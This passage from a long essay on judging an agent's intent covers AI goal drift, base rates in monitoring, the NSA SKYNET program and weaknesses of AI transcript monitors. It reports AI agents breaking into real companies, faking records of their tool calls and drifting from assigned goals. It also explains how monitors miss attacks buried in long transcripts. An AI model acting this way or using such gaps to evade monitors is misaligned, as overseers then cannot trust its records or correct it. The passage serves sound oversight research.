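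The original definition covers only agents that take efficient routes. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (2015), by the same three researchers, extends it to agents that take detours. Allowing for detours can lengthen the worst case but cannot shorten it, because an agent then has more ways of going towards one goal while seeming to head for another. An agent that wants to hide its goal would choose the route that keeps the observer uncertain for longest.

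An overseer rarely has a map of every possible step, so they usually can't calculate an exact figure for a software agent. But they can still ask when the explanations first predict different actions. An agent fixing a bug and an agent planning to steal data might both read the same source files for hours, and the first difference may come only when one of them opens a password file unrelated to the bug. If the passwords are stored among files that everyone needs, even that step is ambiguous, so it helps to keep them somewhere else. And if an agent would act against its users only when given a certain opportunity, and the job never provides one, its actions could be indistinguishable from a harmless agent's for the whole run.

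### When the goal changes during the run

Multiplying the evidence from step 5 by the evidence from step 500 makes sense only if the agent had the same goal at both. If the agent has a 1 per cent chance of taking up a new goal at each step, the chance that it keeps its first goal for 200 steps is about 13 per cent, and the early part of the transcript is a poor guide to what it wants at the end.

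Baker and colleagues' volunteers allowed for a change of goal. After watching the dot go round the wall, they favoured A, but they switched to B after a single clear step towards it. The model with a fixed goal kept rating A more likely because it gave the earlier steps full weight. But an observer who can always suppose a change of mind can explain any path afterwards and can't predict much about the next one, as the last column of the table shows.

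Language-model agents sometimes move away from the goals people give them, which researchers call *goal drift*. Arike, Donoway and colleagues measured it in a simulated investment fund (*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, 2025). They told an agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and no stock was good for both. They then used news articles and emails to press the agent towards the other goal, without ever ordering it to adopt that goal. They scored drift from 0 to 1 by how much less of its budget the agent put into stocks that suited its assigned goal than it did without this pressure.

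Agents given a plain statement of their goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when told to maximise profits, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when told to cut emissions. A firmer instruction to pursue only the assigned goal greatly reduced both sets of scores. In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a means to an end and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always went back to buying stocks that suited the emissions goal, even after 64 steps. But in the hardest version it failed to sell many of the stocks it had bought for profit, and scored 0.72 on a separate measure of drift through inaction. An overseer would have inferred from its purchases that it wanted low emissions, but from its holdings that it wanted profit.

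The best explanation Arike and colleagues found for the drift is that the models were imitating their own earlier behaviour. When they erased the agent's history but kept its portfolio, a longer profit phase no longer produced more drift. Distance from the original instruction was not the main cause, because filling the gap with a long string of repeated text produced much less drift in nearly every case. When they replaced the agents' earlier replies with gibberish, more gibberish led to more drift, though most of the correlations with the original results were not statistically significant.

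If that explanation is right, it affects both the assumption of a stable goal and how much evidence the repeated actions provide. An agent that buys oil shares 20 times may have decided once and then copied its first purchase 19 times. In that case the purchases are dependent cues, and the overseer shouldn't count them as 20 separate signs of what the agent wants.

Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found almost no drift over 30 steps except in the older GPT-4o mini. They then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to the assigned goal. In a longer version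 with a change of task, only GPT-5.1 consistently made a full recovery. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money correctly, but kept the old stocks.

Some of this may not be drift. GPT-5 mini kept the wrong stocks when its instructions didn't make clear whether it had to sell them, and stopped once the instructions were explicit. The results also depended on the task. When Menon and colleagues had models sort patients in a simulated emergency room, nearly all of them recovered after taking over from a model that had drifted. Each experiment used only five or ten random variations, and the models all date from 2025 or earlier. Even so, the study is a reason to be careful about attributing a long transcript to a single goal when several agents have worked on it, because the last agent may be continuing a pattern it would never have started.

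Drift does not necessarily get worse as a run goes on. *Drift No More?* (2025) compared models' replies over many turns with those of a reference model that kept to the user's goal. The gap levelled off, and simple reminders of the goal reduced it.

"Drift" also covers several different failures. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates *commitment drift*, in which the original intention has dropped out of the text the model is working from, from *binding drift*, in which the intention is still there but is no longer linked to the thing it was about. In binding drift, an agent told to delete old test data might delete the wrong folder while still trying to follow the instruction. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a third form, in which a temporary subgoal replaces the main task. For instance, an agent assigned to check other agents'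 answers may keep rejecting good ones because it prioritizes certainty over finishing the job. In each case, an overseer who assumed that the agent was competently pursuing one stable goal would look for a goal that explained the damage, and could infer one that the agent never had.

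## Rare intentions and false alarms

The calculation for the deleted monitor started from a guess that 1 agent in 100 was trying to escape monitoring, and the deletion raised the probability that this agent was doing so to about 8 per cent. If the true figure is 1 in 10,000, the same deletion raises the probability only to about 0.09 per cent. The starting figure matters a great deal when an automated monitor has picked one transcript out of millions because something in it looked odd.

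### Baselines and anomalies

A baseline describes what usually happens. To build one for a coding agent, an overseer decides what to measure, such as which files the agent opens and how long it takes. The overseer then finds the usual range of each measure across thousands of runs of the same model on similar jobs. A run outside any of these ranges is an anomaly.

An anomaly, however rare, is evidence of a bad intention only if that intention would produce it more often than ordinary behaviour does. Suppose an agent writes all the comments in its code in Latin. Perhaps one run in a million does this, but a subversive agent has no more reason to use Latin than any other agent, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. Opening a password file that the job doesn't require may be much more worrying, even if it happens much more often, because a subversive agent has more reason to do it.

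Anomalies are also easy to find if an observer measures enough things. Suppose a monitor checks 80 independent features and treats the most extreme 1 per cent of values on each as unusual. Then 55 per cent of ordinary cases will be unusual in at least one way.

Whether behaviour looks unusual also depends on the comparison group. A nurse who drives across town at three in the morning is unusual among her neighbours but not among nurses. Analysts can avoid this problem by comparing people with their own past, but then they won't notice someone who has been doing the same bad thing all along. Similarly, if a model takes the same improper shortcut in every run, the shortcut is part of its baseline and won't stand out.

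### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1 session in 10,000 is malign and a monitor flags 95 per cent of malign sessions. The table shows the results for a million sessions if the monitor also flags 1 per cent of innocent sessions, or only 0.01 per cent.

| In a million sessions | 1% false positives | 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Malign sessions | 100 | 100 |
| Malign sessions flagged | 95 | 95 |
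| Innocent sessions flagged | 9,999 | 100 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 0.9% | 49% |

In general, if *p* is the base rate, *s* the share of malign sessions that the monitor catches and *f* the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are true is

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Catching every malign session instead of 95 per cent would barely change the result in the 1 per cent column, because nearly all the alarms come from innocent sessions. An alarm there isn't enough to convict an agent, but a session that raises one is more than 90 times as likely to be malign as a session picked at random, and the overseer can set aside the other 99 per cent of sessions.

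A second monitor can remove most of the false alarms. If it had the same error rates and reviewed the 10,094 flagged sessions, it would keep about 90 malign ones and 100 innocent ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be true. This assumes that the two monitors' mistakes are independent, which may not hold for two similar language models.

### SKYNET and the search for couriers

The US National Security Agency (NSA) faced a more extreme version of this problem when it tried to find al-Qaeda couriers from phone records. Its June 2012 slide deck *SKYNET*, which Edward Snowden leaked, describes a search through about 55 million phones in Pakistan for any that behaved like those of known couriers.

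The program used 80 features of each phone's activity, covering its owner's routine, contacts and travel. The Intercept (2015) found examples in a related presentation, including frequently changing SIM card or handset, using a phone only to receive calls, visiting airports and taking overnight trips. Innocent people do all of these things, so the program had to rely on unusual combinations of them.

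The analysts had seven pairs of phone and SIM identifiers from known couriers, which may have belonged to fewer than seven people. They held out each pair in turn, trained the program on the other six, and checked whether it could find the held-out pair. For comparison, they used 100,000 random Pakistani phones and assumed that none belonged to a courier, which was reasonable because couriers are so rare that a sample that size would probably contain very few.

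They first looked for phones close to the couriers' average behaviour. They then tried a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and finally gave it more examples to learn from. The table shows each version's false alarm rate when it missed half of the couriers, and how many false alarms that rate would produce among 55 million phones.

| Method | False alarm rate | False alarms in 55 million phones |
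|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average courier | 20% | 11 million |
| Random forest | 0.18% | 99,000 |
| Random forest with extra examples | 0.008% | 4,400 |

Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* also gives 99,000 false alarms. E-International Relations' *Death by Data* gives 15,000 for the best version, but it applies the rate to everyone in Pakistan. The NSA searched only 55 million phones, which would produce about 4,400 false alarms. That is still a large number for such a rare target. If 100 of the phones belonged to couriers, the program would flag 50 of them, and about 1 alarm in 90 would be true.

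The error rates are unreliable because they rest on small counts. Half of seven couriers is three or four people, and 0.008 per cent of the test phones is eight phones. The analysts also took their extra examples from intelligence reports containing the word "courier" and kept only phones with "interesting" travel patterns. This would have taught the program to look for those patterns, whether or not most couriers travel that way. Patrick Ball, a data scientist quoted by E-International Relations, objected that the results would be "ridiculously optimistic" if the NSA had tested the program on the records used to train it. According to the slides, the analysts held out each known courier, which answers part of this objection but not Ball's complaint that they had too few known cases.

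According to VICE, a declassified report found that only 1.2 per cent of tips from Stellarwind, an earlier NSA screening programme, contributed to identifying a terrorism suspect. Analysts can also misidentify the owner of a phone they are tracking. The source who leaked the Pentagon study of Yemen and Somalia described cases in which analysts discovered, months or years later, that the phone they had been following belonged to the target's mother.

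### The journalist at the top of the list

The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), a fuller copy of the slides, includes the name of the highest-scoring person who had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore. He was probably Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The NSA's analysts labelled him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and noted where he worked. Zaidan denied belonging to either group, and the slides contain no evidence that he was a member of either.

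Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden and received taped messages from him. CPJ (2015), the Committee to Protect Journalists, drew attention to The Intercept's finding that the NSA's information seemed to show a journalist keeping in touch with his sources. The program may have measured his behaviour quite accurately, since he did move and make calls like a courier. But the comparison group was made up of random Pakistanis, who mostly didn't interview militants as part of their work. Other reporters who covered militants would have made a better comparison.

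The slides give Zaidan's number on a terrorism watch list, so the government had apparently suspected him before SKYNET ranked him. The analysts used him to illustrate what the program could do, but if officials had listed him because of the people he met, the program had only detected the same contacts that had already made them suspicious.

The same doubt applies to the analysts' broader evidence that they were "on the right track". The NSA was already monitoring 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones, when chance would have produced fewer than one. The program was therefore much better than chance at finding phones that interested the agency. But those 21 phones may not all have belonged to couriers, since the visible part of the list includes members of Pakistan's own intelligence service. Nobody outside the government knows how many of the other 479 belonged to couriers, if any.

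### Did SKYNET select people for strikes?

The Benton Institute's *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* summarises a 2016 Ars Technica article that connected the program to drone strikes. The evidence for a connection includes a remark by Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, that "we kill people based on metadata".

Hayden wasn't talking about SKYNET in particular, and E-International Relations acknowledges that nobody outside the government knows whether the program ever led to a strike. The slides describe its results as preliminary, and the NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions about how it used them. The CIA also had a good reason to follow couriers instead of killing them, since one had led it to bin Laden the year before. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considers it unlikely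 that the program chose targets by itself, and more likely that people weighed such analysis as one of several sources.

The claim of thousands of deaths goes well beyond this evidence. Thousands of innocent phones might have scored above some threshold, but nothing in the slides shows that a high score led to an attack. Just Security's concern is more modest and harder to dismiss, because uncertainty can enter a decision at several points. Analysts could still decide against someone because of a weak score if they treated it as independent confirmation of a suspicion they already had.

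### Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic found the first three of its unauthorised-access incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It had relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff found that set in August 2026 while collecting material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* dates this incident to January.

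Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. These included its Frontier Red Team's work, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, reinforcement learning, and the logs of subagents, which an agent starts to do part of a job. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 per cent. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

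The first scan checked for internet access, not intent, so the other flagged transcripts weren't false alarms about malign agents. Agents have plenty of ordinary reasons to write a web address. The scan could also have missed an agent that quietly sabotaged its work offline. Even for the four incidents, the search showed only that the models had reached real systems and done harm there, and Anthropic needed a separate investigation to judge why.

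The two searches also show how much a base rate depends on the population. The four incidents comprised seven runs, or about 1 in 69 million transcripts in the wider search if each run counts as one transcript. Six of those runs were among the original 141,000, a rate of about 1 in 23,500. An overseer who applied the rate from the wider search to a cybersecurity test with a faulty internet block would greatly underestimate the risk.

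### Alarms from routine monitoring

Companies have published only a few figures from their everyday monitoring. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) infer from OpenAI's reporting that it escalated between 1 and 10 of every 100,000 internal coding trajectories for review. They also cite Anthropic's figures for its most-used internal platform, where monitors flag 1 or 2 in 1,000 transcripts, or roughly 100,000 a week. People read about 50 of those flagged transcripts each week, or about 1 in 2,000.

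OpenAI's figure counts cases that reached review, while Anthropic's counts flags before further filtering, so the difference between them doesn't mean that OpenAI's agents behave better. Neither figure shows how many alarms were correct. But Anthropic's does limit the false positive rate, because a monitor that flags at most 2 transcripts in 1,000 can't wrongly flag more than that. If 1 transcript in 10,000 were malign and the monitor caught 95 per cent of them, roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its flags would be correct.

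Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind analysed a million coding-agent tasks. According to Fortune (2026), DeepMind said that most flagged events "do not stem from adversarial intent", and more often came from misunderstood instructions or overeagerness. DeepMind didn't say how many events were flagged or how large this majority was, and it didn't explain the remaining cases.

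An alarm can be useful even when the agent meant no harm. DeepMind used its findings to build a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent, partly to prevent accidental data deletion. Stopping a confused agent from wiping a user's files serves that purpose, but an overseer who is counting malign agents should leave the case out.

### What silence shows

Suppose an overseer examines *n* independent cases and finds no malign ones. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives

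*p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 clean cases, the overseer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. Getting the limit down to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean cases. The confidence describes the method: if the rate were above the limit, a clean result would turn up less than 5 per cent of the time.

The rule assumes that the overseer would recognise any malign case they saw. If a monitor catches only half of them, finding none in *n* cases supports a limit of about 6/*n* instead. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends having people check flagged cases to estimate false alarms and a sample of unflagged cases to estimate misses. Estimating misses is much harder when malign cases are rare. In the earlier example, the monitor that flagged 1 per cent of innocent sessions left 5 malign ones among about 990,000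 unflagged sessions. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those at random would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of finding a malign one.

One way round this is to plant test cases. American airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays to see how many they catch. Pistillo and colleagues propose similar tests for the whole chain of monitors and human reviewers. Their organisation, Apollo Research, has already planted failures in agent trajectories to test monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who review the flags.

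The four incidents Anthropic already knew about provided a small test of this sort for its wider search, which found all of them. By the same reasoning as the 3/*n* rule, that result is compatible with a search that misses about half of such incidents. Those four may also have been easier to find because Anthropic knew what they looked like.

Repeated runs may not be independent cases. In four of the seven runs in those incidents, the same model attempted the same test and attacked the same company. A thousand clean runs of one test may likewise amount to far fewer than a thousand independent cases.

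Finally, the limit applies only to conditions like those the overseer observed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's internal monitoring had left out traffic from outside Claude Code, its coding tool, and had missed subagent calls entirely. Clean transcripts from the monitored traffic, however many, could not set a limit for the rest. In the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the agents learned to fake the record of their tool calls, so even a transcript that someone had read might not show what they did.

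An agent can face a new situation even when everything it does is monitored. Before its four incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no intended solution within its scope. Its earlier clean tests, however many, therefore could not put an upper bound on how often a model in that situation would attack a real company.

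## How longer watching changes the observer's judgement

Bayes' rule describes how an observer's belief should change as evidence arrives. Since the 1960s psychologists have measured how people's beliefs actually change, often by presenting a case in stages and recording both their answers and their confidence. If long observation helps, accuracy should rise along with confidence.

### More information, more confidence

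In 1965 Stuart Oskamp gave 32 judges, from undergraduates to practising clinical psychologists, the life story of a fairly ordinary man in four parts. After each part they answered the same 25 questions about his personality and behaviour. Each had five possible answers, so guessing would have got 20 per cent right. Between the first part and the last, accuracy rose from 26 to 28 per cent and average confidence rose from 33 to 53 per cent.

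The judges barely beat guessing even at the end, so the file may have contained little relevant information. A more relevant file might have raised their accuracy, but they didn't notice that this one wasn't making them more accurate.

Slovic, in *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, a 1973 talk to financial researchers, described a similar experiment with eight expert horse-race handicappers, who forecast results from horses' past performance. From 88 kinds of fact about a horse, each handicapper chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 he would most want. He then ranked the horses in 40 past races using each set. According to Collins, in *Additional information*, the handicappers picked the winner 17 per cent of the time with either five facts or 40, while their confidence rose from 19 per cent to more than 30. Three of the eight got worse with more facts and two got better. An excerpt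 from the talk, which Big Al (2020) posted in *Study of Horse Handicappers*, adds that when they judged a race a second time, they changed their rankings more if they had a lot of information than if they had a little.

Eight people is a small sample, and each had put his most useful facts first, so the later facts were bound to add less. But later research with other designs found the same gap. In *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008) reported three studies in which confidence rose more than accuracy. In *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), basketball fans predicted games from statistics such as the half-time score. Telling them the teams' names made them more confident and less accurate, because they relied less on the statistics.

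Richards Heuer, who devised the analysis of competing hypotheses, discussed Oskamp's and Slovic's results in the CIA's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999). He argued that most of the information analysts receive either adds detail about factors they already use or hardly affects the judgement. Such information makes a conclusion feel better supported without making it more likely to be right. Accuracy depends on knowing which few factors matter and having correct values for them. People also misjudge which factors they rely on. When researchers asked stock analysts to rate 50 securities and explain their method, a statistical model of the ratings described the method better than the analysts did.

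The best contrary evidence comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions over three years. On average, the forecasters were 65.4 per cent sure of their favoured outcome and right 63.3 per cent of the time. As a question's closing date approached and news came in, confidence and accuracy rose together.

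| | Accuracy at first | Accuracy at the end | Confidence at first | Confidence at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oskamp's judges, first and last parts of the file | 26% | 28% | 33% | 53% |
| Handicappers, 5 and 40 facts | 17% | 17% | 19% | Over 30% |
| Forecasters, first and last months of the tournament | 57.0% | 76.1% | 59.0% | 76.4% |

The forecasters' questions changed during the tournament, so the last row partly reflects easier questions, but the two measures also rose together within individual questions. The forecasters had several advantages. Much of the news they received bore directly on the answer, they had to divide 100 per cent among all the possible outcomes, and they regularly saw their scores. An hour's training in probability also helped. Untrained people working alone were overconfident by 4.3 percentage points, and trained people working in teams by 0.7. But only 84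 per cent of the outcomes that forecasters rated at 100 per cent came true.

Surveillance analysts and overseers of AI agents could copy the training and the habit of giving every explanation a probability. Regular scores are much harder to arrange. Heuer noted that intelligence analysts get little systematic feedback, and an overseer who wrongly clears an agent may never learn of the mistake.

### Reading character into constrained behaviour

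An observer also must judge how much an act reflects the person rather than the circumstances. In 1967 Edward Jones and Victor Harris asked American students to read a short essay about Fidel Castro's Cuba and estimate the writer's real attitude, on a scale from 10 (against Castro) to 70 (for him). They told some students that the writer had chosen which side to argue, and others that an instructor had assigned the side.

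| | Pro-Castro essay | Anti-Castro essay | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer chose the side | 60 | 17 | 42 |
| Instructor assigned the side | 44 | 23 | 21 |

The students allowed for the assignment, but only by half. If an assigned essay is no evidence of its writer's views, the gap in the second row should have been zero. Psychologists call this error *correspondence bias*, or the fundamental attribution error.

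Many later experiments have reproduced the effect, and some have found what makes it larger or smaller. In 1988 Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed people silent film of a woman who looked anxious, and told some of them that she was discussing embarrassing topics. Viewers who only watched took the topics into account and judged her a less anxious person. Viewers who had to memorise the list of topics while they watched did not, although they could recall the topics well. An analyst typing reports while watching a video feed may have the same difficulty. In 1998 Incheol Choi and Richard Nisbett found that Korean students showed the effect about as much as Americans in the usual version of the experiment. But after the students had written an assigned essay themselves, the Koreans showed it less and the Americans did not improve.

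Michael Morris and Richard Larrick objected in 1995 that inferring a writer's views from an assigned essay may not always be an error. The essay gives no evidence of those views, a likelihood ratio of 1, only if Castro's supporters and opponents would have written it equally readily and equally well. A reader who thinks that opponents would have refused, or would have written a weaker essay, is right to treat a fluent pro-Castro essay as weak evidence that its writer supports him. The size of the error therefore depends on how willing and able the writers were to argue against their own views, which most of the experiments didn't measure.

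The same question arises when an AI agent does something ruthless after a prompt tells it to achieve its goal at any cost. An overseer needs to know how often models without a ruthless goal would do the same when given that prompt.

### Slow motion and camera position

Surveillance video lets an observer replay an act in slow motion, which can make it look more deliberate. *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent* (Converse, Caruso and Burns, 2016) reports four experiments with 1,610 people, using security footage of a murder and broadcast replays of violent contact in American football. Viewers who saw an act in slow motion judged it more intentional than those who saw it at normal speed, partly because they felt the person had had longer to act. Chicago Booth's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* adds that reminding viewers how much time had actually passed weakened the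 effect but did not remove it.

The researchers also simulated juries by drawing 12 participants at a time. According to the University of Virginia, juries of slow-motion viewers were more than three times as likely to be unanimous for first-degree murder. The chance of a unanimous verdict is the product of 12 individual chances, so a threefold difference requires each juror to be only about 10 per cent more likely to choose that verdict (1.1¹² is about 3.1). Real jurors, unlike the simulated ones, discuss the case before they vote.

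In *Slow motion bias*, Hüttner, Sperl and Schroeger (2023) tested whether the impression of extra time explains the effect. They showed people four basketball fouls at normal, half and quarter speed, and labelled each clip with its speed for one group. The labels seemed to reduce that group's overestimates of how long the action had taken. They also lowered ratings of intent overall, but the ratings still rose as the clips got slower. The main analysis used only 40 people, but the result suggests that correcting an observer's sense of time won't be enough to remove the effect.

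Experts may resist the bias towards seeing intent in slow motion. Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, had 80 elite English football officials judge 60 incidents. The officials called 53.8 per cent of the incidents deliberate in slow motion and 56.3 per cent at normal speed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Slow motion made incidents that had earned a yellow card look less serious and those that had earned a red card more serious, which sharpened the distinction between them.

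The two groups of clips in that study differed in content as well as speed, because every clip lasted six seconds and the normal-speed ones therefore showed more of the build-up. The football experiment by Converse and colleagues was weaker in another way, since it used a single tackle and untrained viewers. Slow motion can make an act look more deliberate to ordinary viewers, but it may not do so to professionals trained to judge such acts.

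Camera position also affects judgements of intent. People who watched police incidents through an officer's body camera judged the officer's acts less intentional than people who watched dashboard camera footage, according to *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera*. A body camera shows little of the officer wearing it, while a dashboard camera keeps the officer in view. Drone footage also shows its subject from outside, so it may encourage viewers to see intent, though the experiment didn't test aerial video.

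A person reading an agent's transcript may spend ten minutes on a command that the agent produced in a second. It is unknown whether this affects judgements of intent the way slow-motion video does. The reader at least has the agent's written reasoning, which a video viewer lacks, as a sign of how much planning came before the command.

### Predicting violence from security cameras

People can sometimes read intent from video quite well. Tom Troscianko and colleagues collected 100 clips from British security cameras for *What happens next?* (2004). Eighteen led up to a fight or vandalism, 18 looked as similar as possible to those but led to nothing, and 64 showed ordinary street scenes. Fifty members of the public and 50 professional camera operators rated how likely each clip was to end in trouble. Both groups could tell the clips that led to trouble from the ordinary ones, and even from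 the lookalikes.

Gestures and body position were the most useful clues. Experience made no detectable difference, but most of the professionals were men, and a second experiment left open the possibility that women do better at the task. In a later study of security footage, Christina Howard and colleagues (2013) found that trained operators agreed more than untrained viewers about where to look and what was suspicious. But observers can agree with one another and still be wrong, as the drone crew over Uruzgan were.

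These results suggest that watching people can tell us something about what they will do next. But men who are about to fight square up to each other and look angry, while a man loading a bomb into a car has good reason to look as if he is loading water. Troscianko's observers also had an easier task than most analysts, because nearly one clip in five ended in trouble. Trouble is far rarer on a real street, so observers with the same skill would raise mostly false alarms there.

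### Can a drone watch for too long?

The case for drones rests heavily on their ability to stay over a target for hours while a crew far from danger studies the picture. One argument in international law is that these advantages may encourage mistakes. It draws on *cognitive consistency theory*, which psychologists developed between the 1940s and 1960s. According to this theory, people want their beliefs to fit together, so they tend to overlook or reinterpret whatever conflicts with them, and confirmation bias is one result.

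The argument, applied to drones, starts with a radio intercept or an informant's report, which gives the crew an expectation before it sees anyone. Most of what the camera then shows is ambiguous, and the crew interprets it to fit. Each interpretation seems to support the expectation, which affects how the crew interprets the next ambiguous scene. This can go much further with a drone, which films for hours, than with a fast jet, which passes quickly. A list of behaviours that count as hostile strengthens the effect because the crew looks for them, and colleagues who share the expectation are unlikely to challenge it.

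The argument can't be right in every case, because long observation also supplies evidence that contradicts the crew. The economists Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag worked out which effect wins in *First Impressions Matter* (1999). Suppose that each observation points to the truth with probability θ, which is more than a half. Suppose also that observers misread a share *q* of the observations that contradict whatever they currently believe. Observers who hold the wrong belief will then think that an observation supports it with probability

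(1 − θ) + *q*θ.

If this is more than a half, further watching tends to strengthen the mistake. That happens when

*q* > 1 − 1/(2θ).

When observations are right 60 per cent of the time, longer watching can mislead observers who misread just over one in six of the observations that contradict their view. When observations are right 90 per cent of the time, observers would have to misread more than 44 per cent of the contrary ones. Longer watching is therefore most dangerous when the evidence is ambiguous and the observers are already committed to an interpretation. It is much safer when the evidence is clear, as it was when six months of imagery let reviewers recognise a supposed explosives factory as a probable cotton gin.

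Experiments on whether extra footage strengthens an expectation have given conflicting results. In 1983 John Darley and Paget Gross led students to believe that a schoolgirl came from either a rich or a poor home. Students who knew only this rated her ability about the same in both cases. Others also watched a film of her answering test questions with mixed success. They all saw the same film, but those who thought she was rich rated her clearly higher. When Reuben Baron and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1995, however, the girl's background influenced people who had not seen her take the test, and seeing it reduced that influence.

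There is little direct evidence about military analysts. Maia Cook and Harvey Smallman (2008) gave 27 naval trainee analysts and reservists written cases with equal amounts of evidence for and against a hypothesis. The participants favoured the supporting evidence when choosing what to use, but less so when all the evidence was laid out graphically. However, the study used written reports and didn't test the effect of watching for longer. There seems to be no published experiment in which trained video analysts watch the same scene for different lengths of time and then judge what the people in it intend. Such a test would be cheap, since the armed forces already have the footage and, in some cases, know what the people intended.

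### The ape-language comparison

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers don't want, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers spent years with their animals and often became sure that the apes were using language. When the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird", some observers thought she had coined a name for it, but she may just have noticed water and then a bird.

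Herbert Terrace, who ran a similar project with a chimpanzee called Nim, at first believed that Nim was making sentences. He changed his mind after going back over the videotapes and paying attention to the teachers as well as Nim. In 1979 he reported that Nim often repeated signs his teachers had just made. In years of contact with Nim, the teachers had not noticed that they were prompting him.

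Summerfield and colleagues saw the same faults in studies of scheming. They criticised researchers for relying on striking anecdotes, using words such as "wants" and "deceives" too freely, and lacking a clear theory of what would count as scheming. The prompt may act as the teacher's hands did, pushing a model towards the behaviour that the researcher then reports.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, largely accept the comparison but think it concentrates on concepts, and they also look for technical faults. Some of their examples come from research on *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave more widely. When they scored one set of model answers with different AI judges and cut-offs, the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. They also trained a model on harmless but unpopular opinions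 about art and design, and 5.88 per cent of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. A study that reports a rate of 6 per cent after training on bad examples may therefore have found only the effect of training on something unusual.

Gupta and colleagues want stronger claims to have stronger evidence. A researcher who says a model produced a false statement needs less evidence than one who says the model meant to deceive, or that a particular mechanism inside it caused the deception. Gupta and colleagues don't conclude that human terms are useless or that the findings are false.

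The comparison also has limits. An investigator can rerun a model with the suspicious part of the prompt removed, but Terrace could only replay his tapes and could not repeat a session with the teacher keeping still. Misjudging a chimpanzee's language also put nobody in danger, whereas overlooking a model that really is scheming could do great harm. That is a reason to investigate weak evidence, though not to treat it as stronger than it is. Part of the criticism is also out of date, because the break-ins of 2026 leave little doubt that models will take such actions. The warning from the ape studies still applies to claims about the models' motives.

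## Reading very long AI transcripts

Most of those experiments tested people, but AI models do most of the reading of agents' transcripts because there is far too much text for people to read. Models process text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In English, 500,000 tokens are about 375,000 words, which would take someone 25 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Coding agents' transcripts are often longer, and a large company's agents produce many thousands of them.

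A monitor normally receives a transcript as a single input and returns a score or a yes-or-no answer. Current models can accept a million tokens at a time, but they don't use every part of a long input equally well. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) found that models got worse as their input grew, often unevenly, even at tasks as simple as copying out a series of repeated words. In 2026 two groups tested how length affects monitors and found errors in opposite directions.

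### Missing a bad action

In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger hid bad actions in long transcripts of harmless coding. In one test, they added a single bad action to a command in an ordinary session, either sending some of the user's data to an outside address or downloading and running a script. A monitor should easily recognise either as an attack. A second, subtler test used transcripts in which an agent maliciously disabled a firewall, with harmless sessions added either before them or both before and after. Martin and Roger then asked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro whether the agent had done anything harmful, using instructions similar to those Anthropic gives its own monitors.

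The models missed the firewall attacks 2 to 30 times more often when the attacks came after 800,000 tokens of harmless work than when the models read them alone. These multiples depend heavily on how often a model missed the attacks when it read them alone. For example, a rise from 40 to 80 per cent is only twofold, but it leaves more attacks undetected than a thirtyfold rise from 1 to 30 per cent.

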